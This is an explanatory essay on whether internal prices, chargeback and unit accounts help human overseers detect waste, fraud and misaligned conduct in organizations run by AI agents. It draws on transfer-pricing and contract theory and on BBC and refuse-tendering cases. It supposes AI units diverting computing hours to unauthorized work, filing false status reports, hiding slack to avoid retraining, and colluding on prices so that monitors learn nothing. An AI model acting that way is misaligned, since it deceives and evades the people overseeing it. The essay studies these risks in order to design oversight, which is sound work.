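# Internal markets as a source of oversight signals in large AI-run organizations

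## What is an internal market, and what could an overseer learn from it?

In an internal market, the units of one organization buy from and sell to one another under budgets. A unit is a division, a team or a group of agents with its own task and accounts. In a manufacturing company, for example, the division that makes a part may invoice the division that assembles the product, and each manager is then responsible for the results of one division. The alternative is central direction, in which headquarters assigns work and resources and units do not pay one another. Many organizations mix the two.

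Economists and accountants have mostly studied internal markets as a way to allocate resources and motivate managers. But trade between units also produces prices, bills and separate accounts for each unit, which may help an overseer judge whether the units are doing what they should. The overseer could be an owner, a board, an auditor, a regulator or a human supervisor. Whether these records help has become a more pressing question with AI-run organizations, in which AI agents do most of the work and make most operating decisions while humans oversee from outside or at the top. Those humans can read only a small fraction of what the agents do, and bills and unit accounts might expose waste, fraud or misaligned conduct that they would miss under central direction.

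### The divisional firm

Accountants classify units by what their managers are responsible for. The manager of a cost centre is responsible only for costs, and the manager of a profit centre for both revenues and costs. OpenStax's *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers*, a section of a free accounting textbook, uses a fictional department store in which the custodial department is a cost centre and children's clothing is a profit centre. Each has a budget, which managers compare with actual spending at the end of the month. A budget is soft if headquarters raises it when the unit overspends, and hard if headquarters does not. A unit that expects headquarters to cover its overspending has little reason to consider what things cost.

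A transfer price is the price at which one unit of an organization charges another for a good or service. OpenStax's *Describe the Effects of Various Decisions on Performance Evaluation of Responsibility Centers* gives the example of a soft-drink company whose blending department sells to its bottling department. One department's sale is the other's purchase, so the two cancel out and the company as a whole is no richer. The price matters only because it affects what the two managers do and what an observer can see.

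*Internal Pricing* (Baldenius, 2009), a survey of the theory, describes roughly three ways firms set transfer prices: they copy a market price, start from the seller's cost, or let the buying and selling divisions negotiate. Headquarters usually picks the rule but doesn't set individual prices. In principle it could do better by charging marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, but it typically lacks the information to calculate that for each product.

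Chargeback means billing a unit for its measured use of a shared resource such as computing time. If headquarters instead splits the computing bill by a formula such as headcount, a team pays the same however much computing it uses, so its bill is no evidence of its conduct. OpenStax similarly advises leaving such allocated costs out of a manager's evaluation because the manager cannot control them.

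### Why firms use command, and what prices convey

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms direct production by command, even though markets coordinate it outside them, because using prices has costs. People have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces those contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits. A workman who moves from department Y to department X therefore goes "because he is ordered to do so", not because X now pays more. Coase considered this replacement of prices by direction the distinguishing mark of the firm, but he treated it as a matter of degree. A department store, for example, may assign floor space to its sections by authority or let them bid for it. On this view, a firm that opens an internal market takes back some of the costs it exists to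 avoid, so it needs some benefit in return.

The usual account of that return comes from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. An economy depends on local and temporary knowledge scattered among many people, such as knowledge of an idle machine or a surplus stock. Much of it cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality. Prices pass on a summary instead. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and its users economize without knowing which of the two happened. Hayek compared these users to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

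Hayek thought it very significant that users of tin need not know why it has become scarce, but an overseer does need to know the cause. Suppose the price of computing hours inside a company doubles. The cause could be a heavy but legitimate workload, or a group of agents running something nobody asked for. Users of computing should economize either way, but an overseer has to treat the two cases very differently. Hayek's argument is about coordination among the people who trade, and it does not establish that prices help an overseer. At most, it gives an overseer reason to expect prices to move when something local has changed, and so a hint about when to investigate.

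### Meters, administered prices and refusable prices

An AI-run organization might have a computing unit and a coding unit, each a group of AI agents. The computing unit controls the chips and sells hours on them. The coding unit uses a budget from headquarters to buy hours, and it delivers finished jobs, such as a repaired program or a new feature, to the rest of the organization. Each unit keeps its own books, so every hour sold should appear twice, as a sale and as a purchase. The coding unit should also be able to name the job on which it used each hour.

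The simplest arrangement between the two units is a meter, which records only use, such as how many hours the coding unit drew on Tuesday night. An overseer who also has the list of jobs can search for unexplained use, meaning hours that match no job. This is a form of reconciliation, which means comparing two separately kept records of the same activity and explaining every difference. It doesn't require a price, so when someone credits an internal market with exposing a problem, the metering alone may have exposed it. But an overseer with only a meter cannot tell whether the hours were worth having.

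An administered price is a transfer price that headquarters sets and the units cannot refuse. Chargeback at a fixed rate is an example, since the bill is just the meter reading multiplied by the rate. Expressing computing hours in money lets an overseer add them to the costs of storage, licences and human reviewers, and compare what the coding unit spent per finished job this month with what its budget assumed. Headquarters learns nothing from the rate itself, because it chose the rate. The rate may also be biased upward. Baldenius notes that the selling division often sets or influences the cost standards behind such prices, and that the standards are inflated as a result. Administered prices are also rigid by design, and Hayek acknowledged that prices do their job less perfectly as they grow more rigid.

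A refusable price is a transfer price that the buying unit may decline, by going without or by buying elsewhere. Because the buyer can decline, each purchase also shows that it thought what it bought was worth at least the price. Refusals can be even more informative. In a worked example from OpenStax, the Box Division of a firm called Regal Paper needs 500,000 display coverings and has been buying them from an outside supplier at $12.50 each. The firm's own Paper Division has spare capacity. It can make a covering for $8 in variable costs, or $9 including fixed costs, and it charges outside customers $12. The supplier's $12.50 is an outside benchmark, a price or cost from outside the organization that can be used to check an internal one. If the Paper Division asked $14, the Box Division could stay with its supplier, and headquarters would learn without an audit that something was wrong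 with the internal offer.

An internal market can easily fail to produce this kind of evidence. Headquarters can order divisions to buy inside the firm, which Baldenius lists among its ordinary design choices, and then a buyer's only alternative is to go without. Even with no such order, an input inside a firm often has just one seller and one buyer, so the price they agree on depends on who bargains harder as well as on the good's value. A purchase on a soft budget also shows little about value, because the buyer gives up nothing else to make it.

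Another limit, which matters more for AI agents than for boxes, is that a purchase reflects only the buyer's judgment. If the coding unit wants computing hours for a purpose nobody authorized, it will pay the going price as readily as it would for a real job. A buyer who can refuse the price has a reason to check the seller, so the market can expose an overpriced or shoddy computing unit, but it does much less to check the coding unit. To check the coding unit, the overseer has to trace the hours to the finished jobs and ask whether the recipients of those jobs would have paid for them.

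### Waste, fraud and misaligned conduct

Resources are wasted when they go to an authorized purpose but yield less than they could have. One example is a Stockholm café run by an AI agent, an experiment by the AI safety startup Andon Labs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent began in mid-April with a budget of $21,000, and within about a month had spent over $16,000 of it and made $5,700 in sales. The gap may reflect the set-up costs of a new café, as Andon Labs hoped, but it is harder to justify ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, or canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of the lab's staff suspected that the agent had forgotten earlier orders because they no longer fit in the text it could process at once. There was no deception in this case, or in an anecdote from *Teaming Up with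 AI* (2026) in which a single student accidentally used up a whole course's budget of tokens, the units of text by which AI providers bill.

Fraud adds deceit for gain. The computing unit commits it if it bills for hours that it never supplied.

Conduct is misaligned when an agent pursues something that its principal, the person or body it acts for, did not intend. Diversion is misaligned conduct that uses a unit's resources for a purpose its principal did not authorize. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent that splits its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance evaluation without delivering the software its owner wanted. A failed debugging attempt is not diversion under Pinter's definition, because the agent was trying to do its job. An overseer could not distinguish the two from metered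 usage, since both use computing hours without finishing the job. Some misaligned conduct uses almost no resources. An agent that lies in a status report uses about as much computing as one that writes a true report, so an overseer could not detect the lie from the bill.

So a surprising number in the accounts is not yet evidence of wrongdoing. An oversight signal is an observation that changes how likely an overseer should think misconduct or waste is. In the language of probability:

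odds of misconduct after the observation = odds before × P(observation | misconduct) / P(observation | no misconduct)

If honest units overspend as often as dishonest ones, the fraction equals one and an overspend is no evidence of dishonesty, however alarming it looks. The custodial department in the textbook's store went $980, or 5.2%, over its December budget and spent more than twice the planned amount on cleaning supplies. Managers investigated and found that heavy snow had led to overtime for shovelling and extra spending on salt and mops. They took no corrective action and praised the department's manager. The variance helped them decide where to look, but they had to investigate to learn the cause. An overseer who checks only variances would also miss a coding unit that diverts hours while staying within its budget.

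Internal prices might also discourage bad conduct without detecting it, or detect it without discouraging it. In Pinter's model, competitive prices discourage diversion. As agents divert more, the remaining useful capacity becomes more valuable at the margin, so an agent that puts some weight on the firm's profit has more to lose by diverting further. But the owner in the baseline model does not use prices to catch agents. The owner already knows what the agent wants and cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. A hard budget likewise limits what a unit can waste or divert even if nobody checks the accounts, while a meter that the agents do not know about may detect a great deal of bad conduct without deterring any. Clean accounts are therefore harder to interpret. After headquarters tightens a budget, they may mean that the bad conduct stopped or that it moved somewhere the accounts do not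 cover.

### AI-run organizations in late 2026

As of December 2026, AI-run organizations exist as simulations, as a few small shops and, in partial form, as teams of agents inside ordinary companies. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated e-commerce firm whose agents hold standing roles. The real shops, which follow on from Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run vending machine, include the Stockholm café and Andon Market in San Francisco. At Andon Market, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, who are formally employed by Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026). Luna, which had forgotten the policy it wrote, later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The shop was losing money in September (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*). Inside companies, Qadri and colleagues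 (2026, *Working with Agentic `Teammates'*) studied an agent that several teams at a large technology firm shared as a colleague. Software developers run much larger groups of agents. One developer organizes agents "like a company with specialists" and links their tasks in a graph where finishing one unlocks others, which is closer to central direction than to trade (Wroblewski, 2026, *Crazy Agent Scale*). Structure clearly affects results. In a test by Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026, *The New Science of Managing Agents*), one model solved 35% of 23 hard mathematics problems as independent agents, 57% as a team of four and 78% in an organization that worked in phases.

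Nobody has studied a large AI-run organization with an internal market. *MarketBench* (2026) tests AI agents as market participants, but in a benchmark rather than a working organization. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists as an open question how to build the record-keeping or money that would let agents inside a firm compensate one another. Most of the evidence on internal prices as oversight signals therefore comes from human firms, banks and planned economies, and it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

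The analogy is weak in some places. Hadfield and Koh point out that artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, and that designers might be able to leave out the dislike of work that makes people shirk. If so, some of the old reasons for watching unit accounts disappear. They also stress that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimizing, and that agents may find ways to cheat that humans cannot detect. These are new reasons to watch the accounts. Much of the theory of transfer prices assumes, as Baldenius does, that a manager maximizes the income of one division, typically because the manager's pay depends on it. A coding unit made of AI agents has no salary. Whether it tries to avoid overpaying for an hour of computing depends on its training and instructions, and if it doesn't try, its willingness to pay is poor evidence of what the hour was worth.

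## How does a price between two units carry information?

If an hour of computing has the right price, the coding unit can decide how many hours to buy without knowing anything about chips, and the computing unit can decide how many to supply without knowing anything about code. In the standard account, from Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956), a unit should charge the market price if outsiders trade the same good in a competitive market, and its marginal cost otherwise. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) found almost no disagreement in the literature with the market-price part of this rule. But the rule is meant to ensure that resources are used well, and a price can guide the buyer correctly without helping an overseer tell whether the units are behaving.

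### Hirshleifer's rule

Let R(q) be what the coding unit's work brings in when it uses q hours, before it pays for them, and let C(q) be what the computing unit spends to supply those hours. The organization keeps R(q) − C(q). If each extra hour is less useful than the last, and no cheaper to supply, this is largest at the quantity q* where one more hour would add as much to cost as to revenue:

R′(q*) = C′(q*)

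If the coding unit pays a price t per hour and chooses q itself, it keeps R(q) − tq, so it buys hours until R′(q) = t. If t equals C′(q*), the marginal cost at the best quantity, the unit buys exactly q* hours. At a higher price it would leave worthwhile jobs undone, and at a lower price it would buy hours that cost the organization more than they bring in.

A competitive outside market makes this simpler. If outsiders buy and sell hours freely at $3, every hour the coding unit uses is one the computing unit could have sold for $3. Each hour therefore costs the organization $3, and t should be $3.

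Hirshleifer's rule is hard to apply without an outside market, because to announce C′(q*), headquarters has to know q*, which depends on both the computing unit's costs and the value of the coding unit's jobs. If headquarters knew all that, it could order q* hours directly. The exception is when every hour costs the same to supply, because headquarters then needs only that cost to set the price. A price that headquarters sets by this rule therefore gives the buyer only information that headquarters already had.

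An internal market with many traders might reveal marginal cost without headquarters calculating it. McAdams and Malone (2005), in *Internal Markets for Supply Chain Capacity Allocation*, designed such a market after developing a scenario with the chipmaker Intel. Plant managers sell rights to products for delivery on future dates, and salespeople buy the rights to products they expect to resell. Just before trading closes, a plant could offer further units at what they would cost to make, while salespeople bid what the units would bring in. McAdams and Malone prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as no fixed costs, the market maximizes the firm's profit if traders make every profitable trade. Headquarters needs to observe only each participant's total cost or revenue afterwards, not the marginal figures, so here it learns something new from the price. But a trader big enough to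 move the price may gain by holding back from profitable trades, and an organization with a single computing unit has such a trader.

### What cost-based, negotiated and market-based prices reveal

With one seller and one buyer, firms fall back on the three methods that Baldenius compares. He asks which method leads to the most profitable trades and investments. His models can also show what an outsider could infer from each price.

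Suppose first that the price is based on cost, and that the computing unit reports its own cost and nobody can check the report. An hour really costs $3, and there is no outside supplier. The coding unit would buy 1,000 hours at $3, 500 at $5 and none at $7, with demand falling in a straight line between those prices. If the computing unit knows all this and wants to maximize its own profit, it will report a cost of $5. It then earns $2 on each of 500 hours, or $1,000, whereas a report of $4 or $6 would earn it only $750. As a result, the organization uses half the hours it should.

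The reported $5 is the midpoint between the true cost and the $7 at which the buyer stops buying. If the true cost rises by $2, the report rises by $1. It also rises by $1 if the coding unit finds more valuable work and becomes willing to pay $2 more for every hour. So an overseer who sees the "cost" go from $5 to $6 can't tell whether chips have become more expensive or code has become more valuable. The overseer can work out the true cost from the report only if they know the buyer's demand.

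Headquarters could instead use the seller's actual recorded costs, which are informative only to the extent that headquarters can verify them. Baldenius points out that if headquarters adds a percentage markup so that the seller earns something, the seller earns more by spending more. Adding a fixed number of dollars per hour avoids this.

Negotiation brings the buyer's knowledge into the price as well. The simplest models assume that both managers know each other's costs and revenues. Baldenius finds this odd inside a firm, because headquarters designed the accounting system and it would be strange if the system informed everyone except headquarters. In his more realistic version each manager knows only its own figure and submits a sealed bid. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the cost and the value of an hour could each be anything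 from $0 to $12, with every figure equally likely. Then, over the range where a trade is possible, Baldenius's formulas for the equilibrium give

seller's bid = $3 + ⅔ × cost

buyer's bid = $1 + ⅔ × value

If the hour costs $3 and is worth $9, the seller asks $5, the buyer offers $7, and the price is $6. The price alone reveals little, since a cost of $4.50 and a value of $7.50 would also have led to $6. But an overseer who had both bids could work backwards to $3 and $9, at least if the managers really bid this way, so the bids would be worth storing.

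Under the same formulas, if the hour costs the seller $3 and is worth $5 to the buyer, the seller still asks $5 but the buyer offers only $4.33. They don't trade, although the hour is worth $2 more than it costs. Both units are just trying to get a good price, and neither is wasteful or dishonest. A refusal inside the organization is therefore weaker evidence against the seller than it looks, especially when neither side has anyone else to trade with.

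Baldenius nevertheless finds that the firm usually makes more money when the units negotiate a price than when the seller quotes a cost. If the seller can't see what the hour is worth to this buyer, the quoted cost doesn't reflect that value. A negotiated price partly does, even though the buyer bids less than the hour is worth to it.

A market price is the hardest for the units to distort, provided that neither of them sets it. In Baldenius's model of an imperfect market, the seller also serves outsiders and chooses the price it charges them, while the internal buyer can buy only from this seller. Suppose the coding unit needs a large, fixed number of computing hours and would pay up to $5 for each. The computing unit may then set its outside price at $5, even if it would charge less when serving only outsiders. If headquarters demands a $1 discount for internal buyers, the computing unit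 raises its outside price to $6, although nothing in the market has changed, and the coding unit still pays $5. An overseer who wants an outside benchmark should therefore use prices from sellers the computing unit doesn't control.

Taxes can also make a price misleading. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* gives the example of Ford, which might set a low transfer price on engines built in Germany so that more of its profit appears in Mexico, where taxes are lower. That price would be poor evidence of what the engines cost.

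### When is another measure worth having?

An overseer usually already has a meter, a list of finished jobs and perhaps a complaint or two, so a price is useful only to the extent that it adds information to these. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) shows that a measure is worth using if and only if it adds to what the other measures already reveal about the agent's conduct. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

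In Holmstrom's model a principal pays an agent whose action, a, the principal cannot see. The principal sees a result, x, which depends partly on the action and partly on luck, and may also see some further signal, y. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of result and signal splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

with the action appearing only in the factor that leaves out y. In words, once the principal knows x, the chance of seeing any particular y is the same whatever the agent did. If the probability doesn't split like this, then a contract that uses y can make both parties better off.

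Holmstrom's example is a repairman who looks after a machine. The owner sees how long the machine runs before it breaks down, which depends on both the repairman's care and a component he can't control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control. Knowing which component failed is useful, even though it doesn't measure care, because it changes what the breakdown implies about the repairman's care.

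Under this principle, any informative signal has some value, however noisy it is, if it costs nothing to collect and use. A signal can also keep some of its value when collected sparingly, since Holmstrom shows that it remains informative if the principal looks at it only after a bad result or only at random. An overseer could therefore ask the coding unit for an hour-by-hour explanation only in expensive months. The theorem doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, so it can't settle whether an internal market justifies its cost.

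Holmstrom's "worth using" also refers to use in a pay contract with an agent who dislikes risk. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* that an informative signal can be worthless when limits on the contract, such as a rule that pay cannot fall below zero, prevent the principal from adjusting pay in response. The statistical half of the principle doesn't depend on pay, though, and it refines the odds formula for oversight signals by conditioning both probabilities in the fraction on everything already on record.

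### Two hundred diverted hours

Suppose the coding unit needs 10 hours of computing for each job, at $3 an hour, and delivers 100 jobs a month. It pays $3,000 a month, or $30 a job. One month it uses another 200 hours for unauthorized work, so it pays $3,600 and its cost per job rises 20%, to $36. A supervisor who looks at the unit's account will probably ask about the increase. If the organization instead records only the total drawn from a shared pool of 50,000 hours, the diversion is 0.4% of the total.

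Ordinary variation makes the contrast sharper. Suppose an honest unit's monthly use has a standard deviation of 50 hours, and the pool serves 50 such units that vary independently. The pool's total has a standard deviation of 50 × √50, or about 354 hours. An extra 200 hours is four standard deviations for the unit but little more than half of one for the pool. If the variation follows a bell curve, a reading 200 hours above normal in the unit's own account is about 3,000 times as likely in a month with a 200-hour diversion as in an ordinary month. For the same excess in the pool's total, the ratio is about 1.2, so the overseer should hardly change their mind.

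The figure of 3,000 is weaker evidence of diversion than it seems, because it compares diversion only with ordinary fluctuation. A batch of unusually hard jobs could also take 12 hours each, and the account would look the same. A unit that had persuaded headquarters to budget 12 hours a job would show no overspend.

Detecting the diversion doesn't require a price. The meter shows 12 hours a job instead of 10, which is the same 20% increase. By Holmstrom's test, a bill at a fixed rate of $3 adds no information to that reading. A separate account for the unit and a count of its finished jobs exposed the diversion, and an organization under central direction could keep both.

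A price tells an overseer more when the coding unit can refuse it. Suppose the computing unit charges $4 an hour while outsiders charge $3 for the same thing. The meter still shows 10 hours a job, so an overseer who reads only the meter won't see a problem. If the coding unit has to buy internally, its cost per job rises to $40, but it can only complain. If it may buy elsewhere and has to live within its budget, it saves $1,000 a month by leaving. The computing unit's sales then drop suddenly from 1,000 hours a month to none, which an overseer can easily see.

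An overseer could have compared $4 with $3 on a price list, so the refusal matters more when the list prices are equal but the quality differs. Suppose both suppliers charge $3, but the computing unit's machines are badly maintained and do only five-sixths of the normal work in an hour. Each job then takes 12 hours and costs $36. The diversion produced the same figures, so someone who reads only the meter and the job count may well blame the coding unit for the computing unit's failure.

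Letting the coding unit buy outside can help distinguish slow machines from diverted hours. If slow machines were the problem, the unit has a reason to leave, and afterwards it will need only 10 hours a job. If it was diverting hours, it gains nothing on price or speed by moving, and it will still use 12 hours a job if it does. The overseer has to keep metering after the switch because the departure alone proves little. A unit that is diverting hours might prefer an outside supplier whose machines headquarters can't inspect.

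The signal can also waste money. If the computing unit's chips are idle and another hour would cost only $1 to supply, every hour bought outside for $3 wastes $2, or $2,000 a month. Hirshleifer's rule would set the price at $1 and keep the buyer. But at $1 the coding unit has little reason to look elsewhere, even if the computing unit is quite badly run, so the price that makes the best use of the chips is a poor test of how well people or agents run them.

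### Why a negotiated price might inform owners

Goldman and Gorton (2000), in *The Visible Hand, The Invisible Hand and Efficiency*, ask what owners lose when two firms that trade with each other merge. They had in mind companies like General Motors, which allocated resources internally by managerial authority and whose value added in 1996 was about half of Ireland's national output. Their model is not tested against data, but it is the most direct argument that prices between separate firms carry information that prices within a firm cannot.

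In the model, one agent makes an input and another turns it into a final product. Each works hard or slacks, and no outsider can verify which. In the market version, the agents work for different firms with different owners. After doing their work, they negotiate a price for the input on behalf of their firms. If they agree, the input changes hands, and the second agent finishes the product and sells it. Both owners see the prices of the input and the final product, and each can make their agent's pay depend on both.

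The owners face the same problem the overseer had with the 12-hour jobs, because the final price is the same whether the first agent slacked or the second did. The figures in the table are illustrative. The computing firm makes the input, and the coding firm makes the final product.

| Who works hard | Final price | Input price if both agents know everything | Input price if a slacking buyer can't judge the input |
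|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $120 | $60 | $60 |
| Only the coding agent | $90 | $45 | $45 |
| Only the computing agent | $90 | $45 | $40 |
| Neither | $50 | $25 | $40 |

Goldman and Gorton begin with a benchmark in which the input price adds no information. Each agent knows how hard the other worked, and they split the value of the final product equally, so the input price is always half the final price. An owner who sees a final price of $90 and an input price of $45 knows no more than one who sees only the final price. Since the input price adds no information and separate owners can't coordinate the contracts they offer, the owners do at least as well by merging.

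The input price becomes informative when judging the input takes work. Suppose the coding agent can tell good computing from bad only if it has worked hard itself. If it has slacked, it pays the same price for good and bad input, say $40. The input price then distinguishes the two $90 cases, because $45 means that the computing agent slacked and $40 means that the coding agent did.

The agents can work this out too. A computing agent that has slacked would rather sell for $40 than for $45, because the lower price shifts the blame to the coding agent, and the coding firm is happy to pay less. A coding agent that has slacked would rather pay $45 than $40, and the computing firm is happy to take more. To prevent this, each owner has to ensure that its agent doesn't lose pay by agreeing to the price that reveals who slacked. Goldman and Gorton show that this costs the owners as much as the information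 would have saved them, so the market isn't worth having even though its price is fully informative.

In Goldman and Gorton's model, a market is still worth keeping for the owners in some cases because of how the agents bargain. Suppose the coding agent has slacked and can't judge the input, and a coin toss decides which agent names a price that the other must take or leave. The computing agent would name a high price, say $40, and the coding agent a low one, say $25. Either price reveals that the coding agent slacked, but each owner has to pay for its agent's honesty only about half the time. When the price is $40, the coding firm's owner has paid to stop the coding agent from offering more, and the computing firm's owner learns from the price for free. When the price is $25, the roles are reversed. Goldman and Gorton regard this free information as the essence of a price system.

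This result depends on a particular way of bargaining, and even then the owners don't always want a market. When the extra burden of hard work on the agents is very small or very large, a single owner who controls both contracts does better. A market does better only for part of the range in between.

### Why an internal price doesn't replace it

If the two firms merge, one owner employs both agents. The input passes from one agent to the other without changing owners, so nobody needs to agree on a price for it. The owner sees only the final price, and if it is $90, each agent can blame the other.

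If both agents honestly reported what the input was worth, the owner could use a transfer price to tell who had slacked. Goldman and Gorton consider two ways of making them report honestly, and argue that neither works.

Threatening to stop production and pay nobody if the two reports disagree won't influence the agents. The owner already owns the half-finished product and will finish it even if the reports disagree, because stopping brings in nothing, while finishing brings in up to $120, less the agents' pay. The agents expect this, so they have no reason to report anything that would reduce their pay.

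The owner could instead pay the agents enough that they gain by being honest. This works, but the bonuses cost as much as the information would save.

Between separate firms, the threat is real without anyone having to make it. If the agents fail to agree, the input stays where it is, neither firm sells anything, and a company with no revenue can't pay its agent. Goldman and Gorton emphasize limited liability because it prevents the agent from pursuing the shareholders for its wages, so the agents agree on a revealing price to avoid getting nothing.

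Internal prices sometimes contain information that headquarters lacks. McAdams and Malone describe an experiment at Hewlett-Packard in which employees traded shares in predictions of future printer sales. A share paid $1 if the prediction came true and nothing otherwise, and the market's forecasts were often better than the marketing department's. This doesn't contradict Goldman and Gorton, because the traders were betting on printer sales, and an accurate price didn't expose any trader's laziness. Goldman and Gorton's agents have to reveal their own conduct, which is also what an overseer usually wants to know.

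The argument has a gap because the owner in the model faces the choice only once. An owner who ran thousands of small jobs could accept the loss of stopping a few to show that the threat was serious. The model also rules out side payments between the two agents inside the firm. That assumption favours the owner, because honest reports would be even harder to get if the agents could strike deals.

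### Units with no property and no pay

In an AI-run organization, headquarters owns the chips, the code and whatever the computing and coding units make from them, so in Goldman and Gorton's terms this is the merged firm. If the two units can deal only with each other, a price they negotiate should be no better evidence of their conduct than a report they agreed to file. Making each unit a company would not change this as long as one owner controlled both and could order them to keep trading. The argument is much weaker when the coding unit can buy from outsiders, because the computing unit can then lose the sale. This is a reason to rely on prices a unit can refuse rather than on negotiated ones.

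Human agents in these models distort prices because a revealing price would cost them money. An AI unit without wages lacks that motive, and if it has no other, it might report the truth when asked. But it could have other reasons to hide slack or diversion, such as avoiding retraining or keeping its budget. The overseer also can't respond to the information by adjusting the unit's pay, as Holmstrom's principal does, but can inspect the unit, cut its hours, retrain it or replace it. A price is worth collecting if it could change one of those decisions. If none of them is available, the situation is much like the constrained contracts that Chaigneau and colleagues study.

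Designers might give an AI unit a score in place of a wage, and they could borrow the formulas that McAdams and Malone suggest for human traders. One formula rewards a trader for its own trading profit. Another, which they recommend for internal monopolists, rewards it for the whole firm's profit, so that it gains nothing by holding back supply. This second formula is worse for oversight because an internal overcharge cancels out in the firm's total. A coding unit that seeks only to raise that total has no reason to refuse to pay $4 for an hour that costs $1 to supply. It will keep buying, and the overseer will not see the supplier lose a customer. A refusal to buy is informative only if the unit seeks to raise its own profit.

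The overseer is also trying to find out whether a score actually governs an AI unit's behaviour. Goldman and Gorton assume, for simplicity, that agents bargain in their own firm's interest even though they may slack at their work. An overseer can't assume this of a misaligned unit, but prices can reveal a unit's indifference to its account. A coding unit that keeps paying $4 when equally good hours are available for $3 is either careless about money or getting something else from the computing unit, and either would be worth investigating.

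The concept of effort is easier to apply to AI units. A unit may not find work unpleasant, but if it has another use for computing hours, it gives up that use when it spends them on authorized jobs. Diverting hours to the other use is then the equivalent of slacking. The analogy fails for misconduct that uses no resources, such as a false status report.

I would worry most about the assumption that a buyer that slacked can't judge what it is buying, because Goldman and Gorton's price is informative only if that holds. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, as Hadfield and Koh observed, and two units built on the same model may be able to assess each other's work with very little effort. They would then be in the benchmark case, where the input price is always half the final price and the overseer learns nothing from it. Similar units might also settle on a convenient price without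 the side payments that Goldman and Gorton's model rules out.

On the other hand, the owner's threat to stop a job may be more credible. Halting one of the coding unit's 100 monthly jobs risks only about $30 of computing plus the value of the finished job, and software can halt it automatically whenever the two units' reports conflict. The owner could still override the software for an urgent job, and a budget is a hard limit only if headquarters also refuses to make exceptions.

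## Do internal charges reveal waste?

The owner in Goldman and Gorton's model could not credibly threaten to stop production. A local council can make a similar threat to its own refuse crew by putting the work out to competitive tender, because another crew will empty the bins if its own loses the contract. Outside firms and the in-house crew bid for the same work, and the council can reject any bid.

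### Competitive tendering of refuse collection

In-house crews sometimes won these tenders, so researchers can test whether costs fell because of competition or private ownership. If competition was the cause, in-house crews that had won a tender should be cheaper too, whereas private ownership would save a council money only if it handed the work to a private firm.

The evidence favours competition. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *More Headaches than it's Worth* lists about a dozen studies of waste collection, only one of which found that private collection was itself cheaper. In two of the studies, both on British refuse collection, contracting out went with lower costs. These are a 1986 study by Domberger, Meadowcroft and Thompson and *Cheap rubbish* (Szymanski and Wilkins, 1993), which covers 1981 to 1988. The centre credits the savings to competition, an explanation that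 supports its position as a think tank sceptical of privatization. If it is right, though, some in-house crews had been costing more than necessary, and their councils had not corrected this using their ordinary accounts. Those accounts could show the cost per household, but not what another provider would have charged.

A lower bid can save money without removing waste. Suppose an in-house crew costs £1 million a year and a rival bids £800,000. Some of the £200,000 difference may be idle time, which is waste. Some may be higher wages, and cutting those moves money from the crew to the council without saving any labour. The rival may also plan to miss more streets, or may have bid below its costs in the hope of raising the price later. Domberger, Meadowcroft and Thompson published *Competition and efficiency in refuse collection* (1988) in reply to criticism of the 1986 findings. Whichever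 side was right, a council has to count missed bins and look at pay as well as price to find out why a bid is low.

The in-house bid can mislead too. As McAdams and Malone note, a manager in an internal market gains by hiding other uses for the unit's resources, so a crew might leave the value of its depot out of its price. Tenders are also infrequent. If a crew becomes wasteful a year after winning a five-year contract, the next bids are four years away, and by then there may be fewer firms left to bid.

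### Producer Choice at the BBC

The BBC, the British public broadcaster, went further and let individual programme-makers buy elsewhere if that was cheaper. Until April 1993, they had received studios, camera crews and library loans free. Under a new system called Producer Choice, they had to pay for these from their programme budgets. John Birt, the director-general, divided the corporation into 480 business units to make this possible. According to *No 'Third Way' for Economic Organization* (Deakin, Lourenço and Pratten, 2008), management wanted to find out the indirect costs of programmes, such as buildings and ageing equipment, and to compare its own suppliers with outside ones.

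Spare capacity soon became obvious. Seven weeks after the start, The Independent's *BBC endures unhappy trip to the market* described guests at Television Centre who had hoped to watch a programme being made but found none in production. The outside broadcast and design units were keeping up with competitors, but the studios were struggling. By November the BBC had closed 24 studios and cut 4,600 jobs (Leapman 1993, *BBC trims market system*). Birt credited the system and other efficiency measures with saving more than £100 million in 1993–94.

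It is not clear how much of this the prices revealed. The BBC's *Eng Inf* (1993), a quarterly for its engineering staff, recalls that the corporation was already making radical cuts to its London studios in the autumn of 1991, a year and a half before anybody paid to use one. Managers may have been preparing for the market, since *BBC producer choice and the management of organisational change* (Wegg-Prosser, 1998) dates its introduction from 1991 to 1994. But a booking diary is enough to identify an empty studio, without any prices.

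The same issue of the quarterly describes waste that a diary would miss. Every studio at Television Centre had enough equipment for the most complex productions, such as election night, although few programmes needed it. A diary would show such a studio as fully used on a day when a children's programme occupied it. Once studios had to compete on price, the team refurbishing TC6 cut a third of the planned cost by removing items that were duplicated, customized, rarely used or merely nice to have. A careful engineer could have drawn up a list of these items at any time, but competition gave the studio's managers a reason to ask for it.

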